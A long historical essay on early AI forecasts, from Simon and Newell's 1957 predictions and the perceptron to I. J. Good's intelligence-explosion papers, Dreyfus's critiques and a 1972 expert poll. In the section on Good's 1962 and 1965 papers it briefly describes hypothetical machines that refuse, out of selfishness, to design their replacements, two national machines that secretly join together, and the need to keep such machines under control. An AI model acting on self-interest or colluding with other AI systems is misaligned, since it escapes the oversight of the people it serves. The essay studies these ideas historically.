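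Von Neumann thought computers' capacity was nearly doubling every year. Ten more years of this would have made them about 1,000 times as fast, enough for only three more steps in the same time. Anyone who expected important theorems by 1967 therefore had to expect much better heuristics as well as faster machines.

### Shannon's count of chess games

Chess has the same difficulty on a larger scale. In a 1950 paper on programming a computer to play chess, Shannon took a typical position to have about 30 legal moves. One move by White and a reply by Black can therefore happen in about 30 × 30, or roughly 1,000, ways. A typical game lasts about 40 moves by each side, which gives

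(10³)⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰ possible games

A machine that examined a million games every second would need about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years to go through them all.

Shannon considered two ways around this problem. A program could examine every line of play for a few moves and then estimate who was ahead. Looking three moves ahead for each side would mean examining about a billion positions, which would take about 17 minutes at a million positions a second. Alternatively, the program could look further ahead along only the most promising lines, as strong human players do. Shannon preferred the second approach, and so did Newell and Simon.

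### Four predictions for 1967

Simon made the predictions on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958) explain in *Heuristic Problem Solving* that Simon gave the talk but both were responsible for its content. The audience used mathematics to plan activities such as factory production.

Long extracts on the economics blog Conversable Economist show how the forecast fitted into Simon and Newell's argument. They called a problem well structured if someone can state it in numbers and solve it with a known method. Most of an executive's decisions, they argued, are ill structured. Drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, requires finding the right words rather than calculating a number. Simon and Newell claimed that heuristic programs had begun to solve ill-structured problems.

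They warned that successful examples were "still very few". Besides the Logic Theorist, they mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, another that designed small electric motors, and a fairly good draughts player. Several programs knew the rudiments of chess. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was composing music, and a competent judge had told Simon that the result was interesting. On this basis, and because research was moving quickly, they made four predictions for the next ten years:

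- A computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".
- A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
- A computer would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
- Most theories in psychology would be computer programs or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

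Simon and Newell set a deadline for all four forecasts but gave no probabilities, and only the first forecast has an explicit exception. They added that machines existed "that think, that learn, and that create", and that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind in a "visible future", which they did not date.

### Bellman's objection and Simon's defence

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, protested in a letter to the society's journal, *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (Bellman, 1958). He began with advice for would-be prophets, which he called the Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions." The joke works less well against Simon and Newell, who had given a date, than against forecasters who give none.

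Bellman's more serious objection was to Simon and Newell's vocabulary. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote him as calling it "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully explaining what the words mean. In *Reply* (Simon and Newell, 1958), they answered his charges that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. They wrote that they had not explained the words because the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

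This made their claim clearer but harder to defend. The Logic Theorist learned in the sense that it stored theorems it had proved and used them later. Unlike a student who learns logic, it could not explain logic to someone else or recognise a bad argument in a newspaper. Bellman was right to ask for definitions, because two people could have watched the program work and still disagreed about whether it was thinking.

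Simon never withdrew the predictions. In a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said he would make them again in an equivalent position for the same reasons, and that those reasons were in the original article and had nothing to do with the Turing test. The historian Pamela McCorduck, a friend of Simon's, also asked him to account for the predictions. In *Herbert Simon*, a chapter of *This Could Be Important*, she writes that his explanation did not entirely convince her.

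According to the encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, Simon was more exact about chess, noting that he had been off by a factor of four. The predictions succeeded if their purpose was to identify what machines would eventually do. But the audience had heard a forecast for the next ten years, and a manager who relied on it to plan for 1967 would have wasted a lot of money.

### The perceptron in the newspapers

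Eight months after Simon's talk, the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, a learning system it was funding. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, had designed it as a simplified network of nerve cells. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to be "able to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence", and that later versions would recognise people and translate speech instantly. In the demonstration, an IBM 704 simulating a perceptron learned after fifty attempts to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

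A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. The training procedure raises the weights of the inputs that were on when the perceptron wrongly outputs no, and lowers them when it wrongly outputs yes. If some set of weights gives the right output in every case, the procedure will find such a set.

For some tasks, no such set exists. Suppose a perceptron with two inputs should answer yes when exactly one of them is on. If its weights are a and b and its threshold is t, then a and b must each be greater than t. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer should be no, so t cannot be negative. But then a + b is also greater than t, and the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both inputs are on.

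In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book of much more general results about such limits. Muehlhauser (2016), a review of early AI forecasts, cites a standard textbook's account that funding for neural network research soon almost disappeared. Adding layers removes this particular limit, and today's language models are networks with many layers. Networks descended from the perceptron can now produce speech and text, recognise faces and translate speech. The Navy's list gave no date except for a first machine, expected within about a year, and there is no agreed test for whether a machine is conscious.

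Rosenblatt later complained that the press had covered the announcement with the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds". The reporters exaggerated what one demonstration could prove, but much of their material came from the Navy.

### Managers in the 1980s and "any work that a man can do"

In the *Harvard Business Review* in late 1958, Harold Leavitt, a colleague of Simon's in Pittsburgh, and Thomas Whisler of the University of Chicago predicted how management would change by the 1980s. They used the phrase "information technology" for fast computers, mathematical planning and programs that simulate thinking. Factories had already separated planning a job from doing it, and they expected computers to do the same to middle management. Many middle managers would follow programs written by others and lose pay and status. Senior managers would take back decisions they had delegated, with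 help from researchers and programmers.

Large American companies did cut layers of middle management in the 1980s, but foreign competition and takeovers also gave them reasons to do so. The number of managers in the United States kept growing. Cheap desktop computers could move information down to junior staff, which Leavitt and Whisler had not expected when computers were expensive central machines.

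Simon went further and predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". McCorduck dates this to 1965, but Muehlhauser correctly dates it to 1960, so the twenty years ended in 1980, not 1985. Simon wrote the sentence in an essay on whether machines would manage the corporation, published in a 1960 collection about business in 1985. He reprinted the essay in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, which most later writers cite as the source.

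Muehlhauser argues that people exaggerate this forecast by quoting the sentence alone. Simon went on to write that people would keep their jobs through comparative advantage, which depends on what each worker gives up to do a task. Suppose a machine can write 100 letters or clean 10 offices in a day, and a person can write 10 letters or clean 5 offices. The machine is faster at both, but it gives up 10 letters for each office it cleans, while the person gives up only 2. An employer with a limited number of machines therefore gets more done by having people clean.

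Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in face-to-face services. Wiener's comparison of machines with slave labour shows the weakness of this argument. If machines are cheap enough, an employer will buy another one to clean the offices instead of hiring a person.

The context changes the meaning of Simon's forecast about employment, but not of his forecast about what machines could do. He still wrote that they would be able to do "any work", and in 1980 no machine could tidy a kitchen or hold an ordinary conversation. He was much more accurate about which jobs people would keep than about when machines would reach that ability.

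### Chess, 1967 to 2006

When the ten years ended in November 1967, the best-known chess program was Mac Hack, which Richard Greenblatt had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It entered local tournaments that year and reached a rating of about 1,400. (It also beat Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of the field.) World champions were rated above 2,600. The standard formula gives a player who is 1,200 points weaker an expected score of

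1 ÷ (1 + 10^(1200/400)) = 1/1,001

or about one point in a thousand games against the champion.

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997, but people disagreed about whether this met the prediction. Crocker (1997), writing on an internet mailing list, argued that it did not, because IBM had tuned the machine to beat one man and it would probably have failed in the qualifying rounds. The match was also not for the world title, which was open only to human players, but Simon and Newell had made an exception for that case. Crocker's doubt about other opponents became much weaker in 2006, when the commercial program Deep Fritz beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by four games to two.

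Deep Blue succeeded largely through the approach Shannon had liked less. It examined up to about 200 million positions a second, so it could have examined the billion positions in Shannon's example in five seconds. Joe Hoane, one of its programmers, said that it played through "sheer speed of calculation", and Gigerenzer and Goldstein conclude that Simon predicted the win but not the method. Hoane was exaggerating a little, since grandmasters had helped IBM with the openings and judging positions. Still, the win does not support Simon's reason for expecting it, that programmers would copy the heuristics of human experts.

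Later programs partly support the Dartmouth claim that programming was the main obstacle. In 2009 a chess program on a mobile phone played at grandmaster level and examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about one ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. But if each position took even 1,000 operations, JOHNNIAC could have examined only 15 a second. Better programs would have helped a great deal in 1957, though probably not enough to produce a champion.

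In a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, McCorduck and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum recalled that early researchers thought whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human thought. Deep Blue could only play chess, so the first prediction came true without the insight into human thought that had made the prediction seem important.

### An important new theorem

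No program had met the second prediction by 1967. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map, but they planned the proof themselves and used the computer to check a very large number of cases.

The Robbins problem is a better candidate. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three short equations are enough to produce all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Several good mathematicians tried to answer the question and failed. In October 1996 EQP, a program William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory, proved that the three equations are enough, after about eight days of computing. People and other programs then checked the proof, which was short enough to follow by hand.

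EQP certainly proved something new, but whether it met the prediction depends on the words "discover" and "important". Robbins had supplied the question, so EQP did not "discover" the theorem if that includes thinking of it. Specialists had worked on the problem for sixty years, but few others needed the answer, so mathematicians could reasonably disagree about whether the theorem was "important".

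More candidates appeared in 2025 and 2026, verified in different ways. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method mathematicians had derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 work. Anyone can check the new method by working through the algebra.

An OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but the claim had been refuted by the end of October. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers, which was useful but produced no new theorem.

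In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof for another of Erdős's problems, number 728. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it, which is very strong evidence that the proof is correct. However, Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended question, and mathematicians first had to repair Erdős's wording of this problem. A proof written in ordinary language still needs expert readers, who can miss mistakes.

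Machines have proved new theorems, though the first clear case came about thirty years after the deadline. Formal checking makes it much easier to agree that a result is correct, but it does not help establish whether the result is important. Mathematicians judge importance, often years later, by how much other work a theorem makes possible.

### Music and psychology

The Illinois composers, Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson, programmed ILLIAC to choose notes at random and reject those that broke the rules of counterpoint. Their *Illiac Suite* attracted more curiosity than praise. In 1962 the Greek composer Iannis Xenakis used an IBM computer to calculate the notes of *ST/10*, which is a stronger case for the deadline having been met. Critics took Xenakis seriously, but he had devised the method and edited the output, so most people would say that he, rather than the computer, wrote the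 piece.

In the 1990s, an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence for real Bach. This shows that the program could copy a style, but the listeners were not critics judging a new work on its merits. Simon and Newell did not say how many critics had to approve, or whether the critics should know that a computer was the composer, so supporters and sceptics can both find evidence for their view. Still, nobody has a good case that the prediction came true by 1967 without a human composer's help.

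Psychologists were slow to adopt computer programs as theories, even in places that seemed likely to welcome them. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies had its own computer, but Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that it ran no simulations of thinking as late as 1969. In 1965–66 the computer was used for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Simon could offer research money to colleagues in his own department, but most of them still did not join him.

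This changed when psychologists got personal computers in the late 1970s. Simon estimated that the number of researchers at his university who studied the mind as an information processor doubled or tripled between about 1973 and 1979. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that scientists more readily accept a theory based on a tool once they use the tool themselves, and Simon found this explanation of the delay convincing.

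The fourth prediction failed by its deadline, but its wording makes it hard to judge whether it came true later. Few psychological theories are working programs. Many describe attention or memory as information processing, and Simon could have counted some of these as qualitative statements about programs. Judging whether they make up "most theories in psychology" would require deciding which descriptions qualify and counting them.

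## Machines that assist thought or design better machines, 1952 to 1960

Simon and Newell predicted what computers would do in chess, mathematics, music and psychology. Other researchers of the 1950s made broader predictions. Some expected machines to strengthen human thought in any field, and others expected machines to take over the work of improving machines.

### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

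W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who worked on cybernetics, thought that social and economic problems had outgrown human intelligence. Tests had found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200, so he saw little point in waiting for a genius. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956), he compared this with the Romans, who could have bred stronger slaves but needed a steam engine. A modern worker might control a thousand horsepower, while his own muscles supplied a tenth of one. An amplifier with the same ratio of 10,000 would give someone of average intelligence an IQ of a million. (The figure is only rhetoric, since an IQ score describes a person's place among other people.)

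Ashby treated intelligence as a power of selection. He thought producing answers was easy, because any random process will eventually produce all of them. His example was the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, which has 13 symbols. If each symbol could be any of 50 letters and signs, there are 50¹³, or about 2⁷³, possible strings, so 73 yes-or-no choices pick out one. Ashby calculated that the left and right turns of colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read as such choices, produce the equation more than 100,000 times a second. They also produce the false equations of the same length. Ashby wrote that a child who learns mathematics becomes "not more but less productive", because the child stops writing the false ones.

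Critics argued that a machine could select only what its designer had made it select. Ashby replied that a small selection can lead to a larger one, much as a stoker's small effort in shovelling coal releases enough energy to run a whole factory. For example, someone who knows two plumbers decides to call Green instead of Brown, a selection of one bit. A secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits.

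The extra selection must have a source, which in this example is the directory that someone had to compile. Ashby's machine would get it from trial and error. The designer specifies a test for an acceptable answer, and the machine makes random changes until an answer passes. Ashby had already built a device called the Homeostat that did this with four needles. When the needles left their central positions, the device tried random settings from a stock of about 300,000 until it found one that kept them centered. Ashby did not know in advance which settings would work.

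He hoped to use the method on whole societies. One of his tests required fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and an income of at least £500 a year for every family. Wiener's warning about goals applies here, because a machine could meet the unemployment requirement by conscripting the unemployed.

A search through so many possibilities might also take too long. Ashby illustrated this with a chess position in which each side has ten men with about six moves each. He estimated that checking two moves by each side would take nearly a billion billion years at a million possibilities a second, but he calculated as if all ten men moved at once. A chess player moves one man at a time, so each turn offers about 60 choices, and four turns give 60⁴, or about 13 million possibilities, which the same machine could check in about 13 seconds.

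His general point holds despite the slip, because larger problems do have too many combinations to test. If a solution consisted of 1,000 settings with 100 possible values each, testing every combination would take 100¹⁰⁰⁰ trials. If the machine could judge each setting separately, it would need only 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one per second. In the best case, each yes-or-no question would halve the remaining possibilities, and 6,644 answers would be enough.

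Real problems lie somewhere between these extremes. For example, the best wage for skilled workers depends on how much a country invests in industry, so nobody can settle the two separately. Ashby thought parts of an economy often behave independently for a time, but he admitted the question needed more study.

Another of Ashby's shortcuts was better founded. If small changes in a setting produce small changes in the result, a machine can move towards a good answer step by step. He thought chess was a misleading test of a mechanical brain because moving a rook one square can completely change the value of a position. Developers now train large language models by changing billions of parameters in small repeated steps that reduce the error, which works only because the error changes smoothly. The introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, which reprints Ashby's article,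 adds that a program had since beaten the world champion at backgammon, and by then it was clear that a designer's ability does not limit the machine's.

### Licklider's partnership

Ashby's machine would work alone once someone had set the goal, but J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, expected people and computers to work on problems together. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, published in March 1960, he reported that he had kept a record of his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He wanted computers to do this work while people set the goals, suggested hypotheses and judged the results.

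Licklider's record also implies a limit on how much the partnership could have sped up his work. If a computer had done all his preparation instantly, he would have worked 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7, times as fast. To work faster still, he would have needed the computer to take over some of the remaining 15 per cent.

An air force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop a partnership between people and computers, which left fifteen to use it, but he added that the fifteen might be 10 or 500. Machines would therefore stop needing a human partner between 1975 and 2465. Licklider was open about his uncertainty, but the range is too wide to be useful for planning, and the later date can't be tested until 2465.

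Licklider's estimate of five years to develop the partnership between people and computers was much more accurate. By the mid-1960s, researchers at several American universities were working directly with large computers through typewriter terminals. Licklider helped bring this about, because from 1962 he ran the Pentagon office that funded much of the work.

### McCulloch's better-adapted machines

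Von Neumann had argued that a machine above some threshold of complexity can build others as complex as itself, but he left open who would design any improvements. In September 1952, Warren McCulloch suggested in *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots* that the machine could learn what to improve. He described a machine that learns chess from opponents who stop playing whenever it makes an illegal move, and wrote that a self-reproducing machine with the same ability to learn "could make other machines better adapted to its environment".

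McCulloch gave no date and made no claim about speed. He was more interested in the past and suggested that humanity might be the product of simpler robots making better ones, "back to the primordial slime". If so, the process had been running for billions of years without accelerating explosively. He also saw a risk in machines that learn their rules from experience. If an opponent cheated consistently, the machine would learn cheating as one of the rules.

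### Good's lecture of December 1958

I. J. Good added the claim about speed in a lecture at an IBM laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December 1958. IBM printed the lecture the following June. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, dates the idea of an intelligence explosion to this text. Good's later papers also cite his 1951 review of a book by Hartree, so he may have had the idea several years earlier.

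Most of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is about the brain and Rosenblatt's perceptron. Good had heard that Rosenblatt, at a recent symposium, had replaced his earlier mathematics and then said that the replacement was wrong too. The first contribution Good listed for Rosenblatt was choosing a good name, which had brought publicity and a $100,000 grant. But Good thought research on such networks was worthwhile, because they might copy the brain's structure before anyone understood how it worked.

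Good thought the brain probably had one advantage over the computers of the time, which was that it did many things at once. He compared the brain with a way of indexing documents on punched cards, in which each subject has several holes at random positions and a card carries the holes for all its subjects. A card with 40 positions can represent only 40 subjects if each position stands for one subject, but there are about 138 billion ways to punch half of the positions. He concluded that each nerve cell probably takes part in many different ideas, and that much of the brain is active at any time.

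Good also thought the brain's detailed wiring was partly random at birth, because even identical twins have different fingerprints and the brain is much more complicated. Builders could therefore start with a partly random network and train it, which would avoid some design problems that nobody knew how to solve. He expected the machine to combine such networks with an ordinary computer, which would do the parts of thinking that people had fully analysed.

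He guessed that "a really useful" artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant it would arrive between 1972 and 1988, assuming that people would succeed within a hundred years. He thought that was more likely than not. The brain's large number of nerve cells made the task harder, but he expected electronic parts to be perhaps a million times as fast as nerve cells within ten years. He also thought engineers could search for good designs more intelligently than evolution had.

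He predicted that once a machine was good enough, "say at a cost of $100,000,000", people could use it to design a better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur", he wrote. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. The result could be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving people but did not explain how to do it.

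Good expected little warning because he thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a "critical size". The world would then go very quickly from no good machines to a great many. He therefore favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, to lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. This part of the forecast has not held up well. People have paid to use language models for years and still have to work, so machines can be useful well before they set off an explosion.

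### The papers of 1962 and 1965

Good described the route in more detail in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). Building a machine with the potential intelligence of a small lizard would be the hard part. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times as much, but going from there to a baby Newton would require only "a further small percentage increase in cost". People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

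The step from baby to Newton implies that progress would be fastest just as machines reached human level. Biology gives this some support, since Newton's brain was not many times the size of anyone else's. But the resources needed to grow a brain are poor evidence of the resources needed to design one. Good mentioned in a note that too large a brain might have insurmountable problems of organisation and be "mentally unbalanced", though he preferred other explanations for why people were not cleverer.

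He also considered that the machines might be selfish and refuse to design their own replacements, but he thought people could let them improve themselves instead. He wanted the United Nations eventually to control a single machine, in case several came into conflict. If the United States and Russia each built one, he supposed that the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together, but he did not explain why they would want to.

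*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". B. V. Bowden, a British computer pioneer, had said on television that nobody needed a machine as intelligent as a person, because having children was an easier way to produce human brains. Good replied that if such a machine could be built, spending twice as much would probably make it ultraintelligent.

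His dates moved later over the three papers:

| Work | What would exist | Date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture of 1958 | A really useful artificial brain | 1972–1988 | More likely than not within 100 years |
| Paper of 1962 | A machine that redesigns itself | 1978 | "My guess" |
| Paper of 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | By the end of the century | "More probable than not" |

The 1962 date is exactly twenty years after the lecture, so he had not yet changed his central estimate. None of the dates proved right, but he described the machine much more accurately. In 1965 he expected a very large artificial neural network that had many parts working at once, handled ordinary language very well, and was trained by rewards and punishments. Today's leading systems have all of these features, though they do not use the tiny radio transmitters he suggested for connecting the artificial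 neurons.

Good also estimated the value of an ultraintelligent machine. An economist had put John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100 billion or more, so Good used the "keynes" as a unit and suggested that the machine would be worth a million of them. Simulating every nerve cell in a brain might cost $100 billion, at $10 per cell, but he doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million.

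By these figures, even a one-in-a-billion chance of success would justify investing £100 million. But Good admitted that the machine's value could be positive or negative, because people might become redundant. If a bad outcome would do as much harm as a good one would do good, the investment would be worthwhile only if the good outcome were more likely, however valuable it would be.

Much like Licklider, he expected that until the machine arrived, the best intellectual work would come from people and computers working closely together. He thought that what these partnerships achieved by about 1980 would persuade people to pay for further development.

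### The argument for an explosion

James Barrat, writing on Gizmodo, calls the 1965 argument "a simple and elegant proof". It has five parts:

1. People can build a machine that is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. Each new machine can design a better one in turn.
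5. The improvements stay large enough, and arrive quickly enough, to leave human intelligence far behind.

If a better machine is possible at all, the third statement follows from the first two, because people designed the first machine and it is better at designing than they are. The last two statements do not follow, because a more intelligent designer also starts from a better design, which may be harder to improve. In 1962 Good had allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. In 1965 he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

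### When improvement feeds on itself

A simple formula shows how much depends on the fifth statement. Suppose that the first round of redesign adds an amount *d* to a machine's ability, and each later round adds *r* times as much as the one before. After *n* rounds, the total gain is

d + dr + dr² + … + drⁿ⁻¹

If the first round adds 10 points on some scale of ability, then:

| r | Second round | Third round | Total after ten rounds | Afterwards |
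|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | About 20 | Never passes 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 | Gains 10 a round |
| 1.5 | 15 | 22.5 | About 1,133 | Gains keep growing |

When *r* is below 1, improvements shrink and their total never passes *d*/(1 − *r*). When *r* is 1, growth is steady, and when *r* is above 1, growth accelerates. The same threshold explains Good's phrase "critical size", because a nuclear chain reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes fewer than one more to split on average, and grows if each causes more than one.

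The time each round takes also matters. If *r* is 1.5 but each round takes twice as long as the last, the gain per year falls by a quarter each round, so progress slows even though every round achieves more. If each round instead takes half as long as the last, the result is a singularity like the one in von Foerster's population formula, unless a physical limit stops it first.

Good's premises do not determine *r*. The Logic Theorist is a discouraging example, because a machine ten times as fast could have found proofs only about one step longer. But a more intelligent machine might find better heuristics, which could help much more than more speed would.

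*r* can also change over time. Improvement might accelerate for several rounds and then slow as the machines approached a ceiling, so the explosion would be real but limited. Yudkowsky describes the subject as the growth that comes from reinvesting intelligence in producing more intelligence, and treats it as an open problem.

### Measuring the return

In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, which uses the company's Gemini language models to write and test programs, had made one of the routines for training Gemini 23 per cent faster, reducing Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. The routine must therefore have taken only about a twentieth of the training time to begin with, and speeding it up further could never have saved more than that. Licklider's partnership between people and computers had the same kind of limit, because it would have sped up only part of the work.

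An AI system had improved the process that produces its successors, so the loop that Good described was working. But if each round made training 1 per cent faster, training speed would take about 70 rounds to double. Researchers also cannot tell from one result whether *r* is above or below 1. They would have to compare the gains from at least two successive rounds and separate them from the effects of extra staff, money and computers.

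The share of research that machines perform does not give *r* either. If machines did half of a laboratory's work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the laboratory would work only twice as fast. People may also misjudge how much the machines speed up their own work. In a 2025 trial, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, chose at random whether 16 experienced programmers could use AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with the tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the trial does not show how they affect programmers' speed now, but it is a good reason to time the work rather than rely on researchers' own estimates.

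## How critics, historians and forecasters have judged the record

In 1964 the RAND Corporation, where Newell had worked on the Logic Theorist, brought in the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to assess its research on artificial intelligence. According to Brey (2001), he got the job through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND. Dreyfus accepted that Newell and Simon's programs could solve certain kinds of problem, but concluded that they had given no insight into intelligence. Newell and Simon criticised his report vigorously.

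### Dreyfus on early success

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, attributed the optimism of the time to programmers' early success in making computers do some simple intelligent things, and to their assumption that harder things differed only in complexity. They concluded that someone could write a program for any mental performance.

Dreyfus thought the researchers' results were real but did not show progress towards automated thinking. He compared the researchers to alchemists, who could distil mercury from what looked like dirt and thought they were on the way to making gold. He wrote that, by the same standard, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon.

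The tree-climber is higher, but his method stops working at the top of the tree. A forecaster therefore needs a reason to think that the method behind the first success will also work for the remaining steps. The Logic Theorist's running times rose steeply, which was a reason to doubt that it would.

Dreyfus also tried to identify where progress would stop. Dreyfus named three human abilities that he thought programs for digital computers left out:

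- **Fringe consciousness** is awareness of things in the background. A chess player may sense that one side of the board is weak before examining any moves.
- **Essence/accident discrimination** is the ability to separate what matters in a problem from what happens to be there.
- **Ambiguity tolerance** is the ability to understand a remark from its context without first listing everything it could mean.

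Hubert Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas and thought that programs could handle two of them, routine associations and simple formal problems. He thought significant progress in the other two, which included chess and ordinary language, would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", of which the only existing example was the human brain.

Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology replied in 1968 with a long memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He accused Dreyfus of treating his inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none existed. He also found "nothing but muddle" in Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play draughts but not chess.

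Papert was right about the logic, and Bar-Hillel had made a similar mistake about translation. But people who promise a chess champion within ten years need some idea of how to build one, and Papert's objection does not supply that idea. He also reported being told that defending Simon was beside the point, because others really had made false claims about the field's achievements.

Dreyfus's limits have not held. He had put draughts and chess on opposite sides of the limit of what computers could do, but a draughts program became the man-machine world champion in 1994 and Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) lists two further things computers have since managed, understandable translation and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of wordplay. Dreyfus had written that "the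 boundary may be near" and that researchers should think in the long run about "non-digital automata", but digital machines did all of these things.

Muehlhauser judges Dreyfus more kindly, finding his critique largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. He thinks that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s. Those methods failed at ordinary language, and the systems that now handle it learn from examples. In his own summary, however, Dreyfus asks for a different sort of computer rather than a different sort of program. Armstrong and colleagues therefore give no weight to his later statement that he had never called artificial intelligence impossible.

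One reader of *AI prediction case study 2*, an online version of the analysis, thought there was nothing to learn from Dreyfus because he always said "never". If 75 per cent of the items in a test belong to class A, a program that always answers A will score 75 per cent without being able to tell the classes apart. Comparison with such a program is a good way to judge someone with a long list of forecasts, but in 1965 Dreyfus said that half of the areas he considered were programmable. A fairer test would list the tasks he put on each side and check whether machines mastered the programmable ones much earlier. The draughts and chess results count against him.

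### Sceptics inside the field

Dreyfus was an outsider, but some insiders had doubts too. Muehlhauser read several histories of the field and many of the famous forecasts in their original context. He concluded that excitement peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. Most early papers gave no date for human-level machines. He also suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write about the subject.

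He found a revealing argument in the record of a 1961 panel discussion. John Pierce, who later chaired the government committee on machine translation, described what computers still did badly. McCarthy told Pierce that his general picture was "almost completely false" because it was based on the machines and methods of the day. Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed IBM 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce asked, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

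Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, yet he told the same panel that attempts to simulate thought had had only qualified success. He suspected that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which no single part has an easily described job. This fairly describes a modern neural network, although programmers built such networks by writing new programs for digital machines. Two years later he wrote that machines cleverer than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

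Muehlhauser guesses that if he had read the arguments in the early 1960s, he might have believed the optimists after less than 15 hours of reading, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He admits that he cannot know this, because he has only ever read the arguments knowing how things turned out.

These examples show that not everyone was optimistic, but a handful of quotations cannot show how common optimism was. Moravec, a roboticist, later wrote that McCarthy started his Stanford project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in ten years. To find out how common such optimism was, someone would have to record every forecast, including the unremarkable ones, in a random sample of papers, letters and grant applications from about 1955 to 1965.

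### Michie's poll of 1972

The earliest known survey came too late to answer that question directly. Donald Michie, who led research on machine intelligence in Edinburgh, published the results of a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. They estimated how long it would take to build a computing system as intelligent as an adult human.

Michie gave the answers only as a graph, and later readings of it differ slightly. Sotala's *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports 63 answers. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) labels its figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people.

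| Years until adult human level | Sotala | Müller and Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 | 17 |
| 50 | 20 | 19 |
| More than 50 | 26 | 25 |

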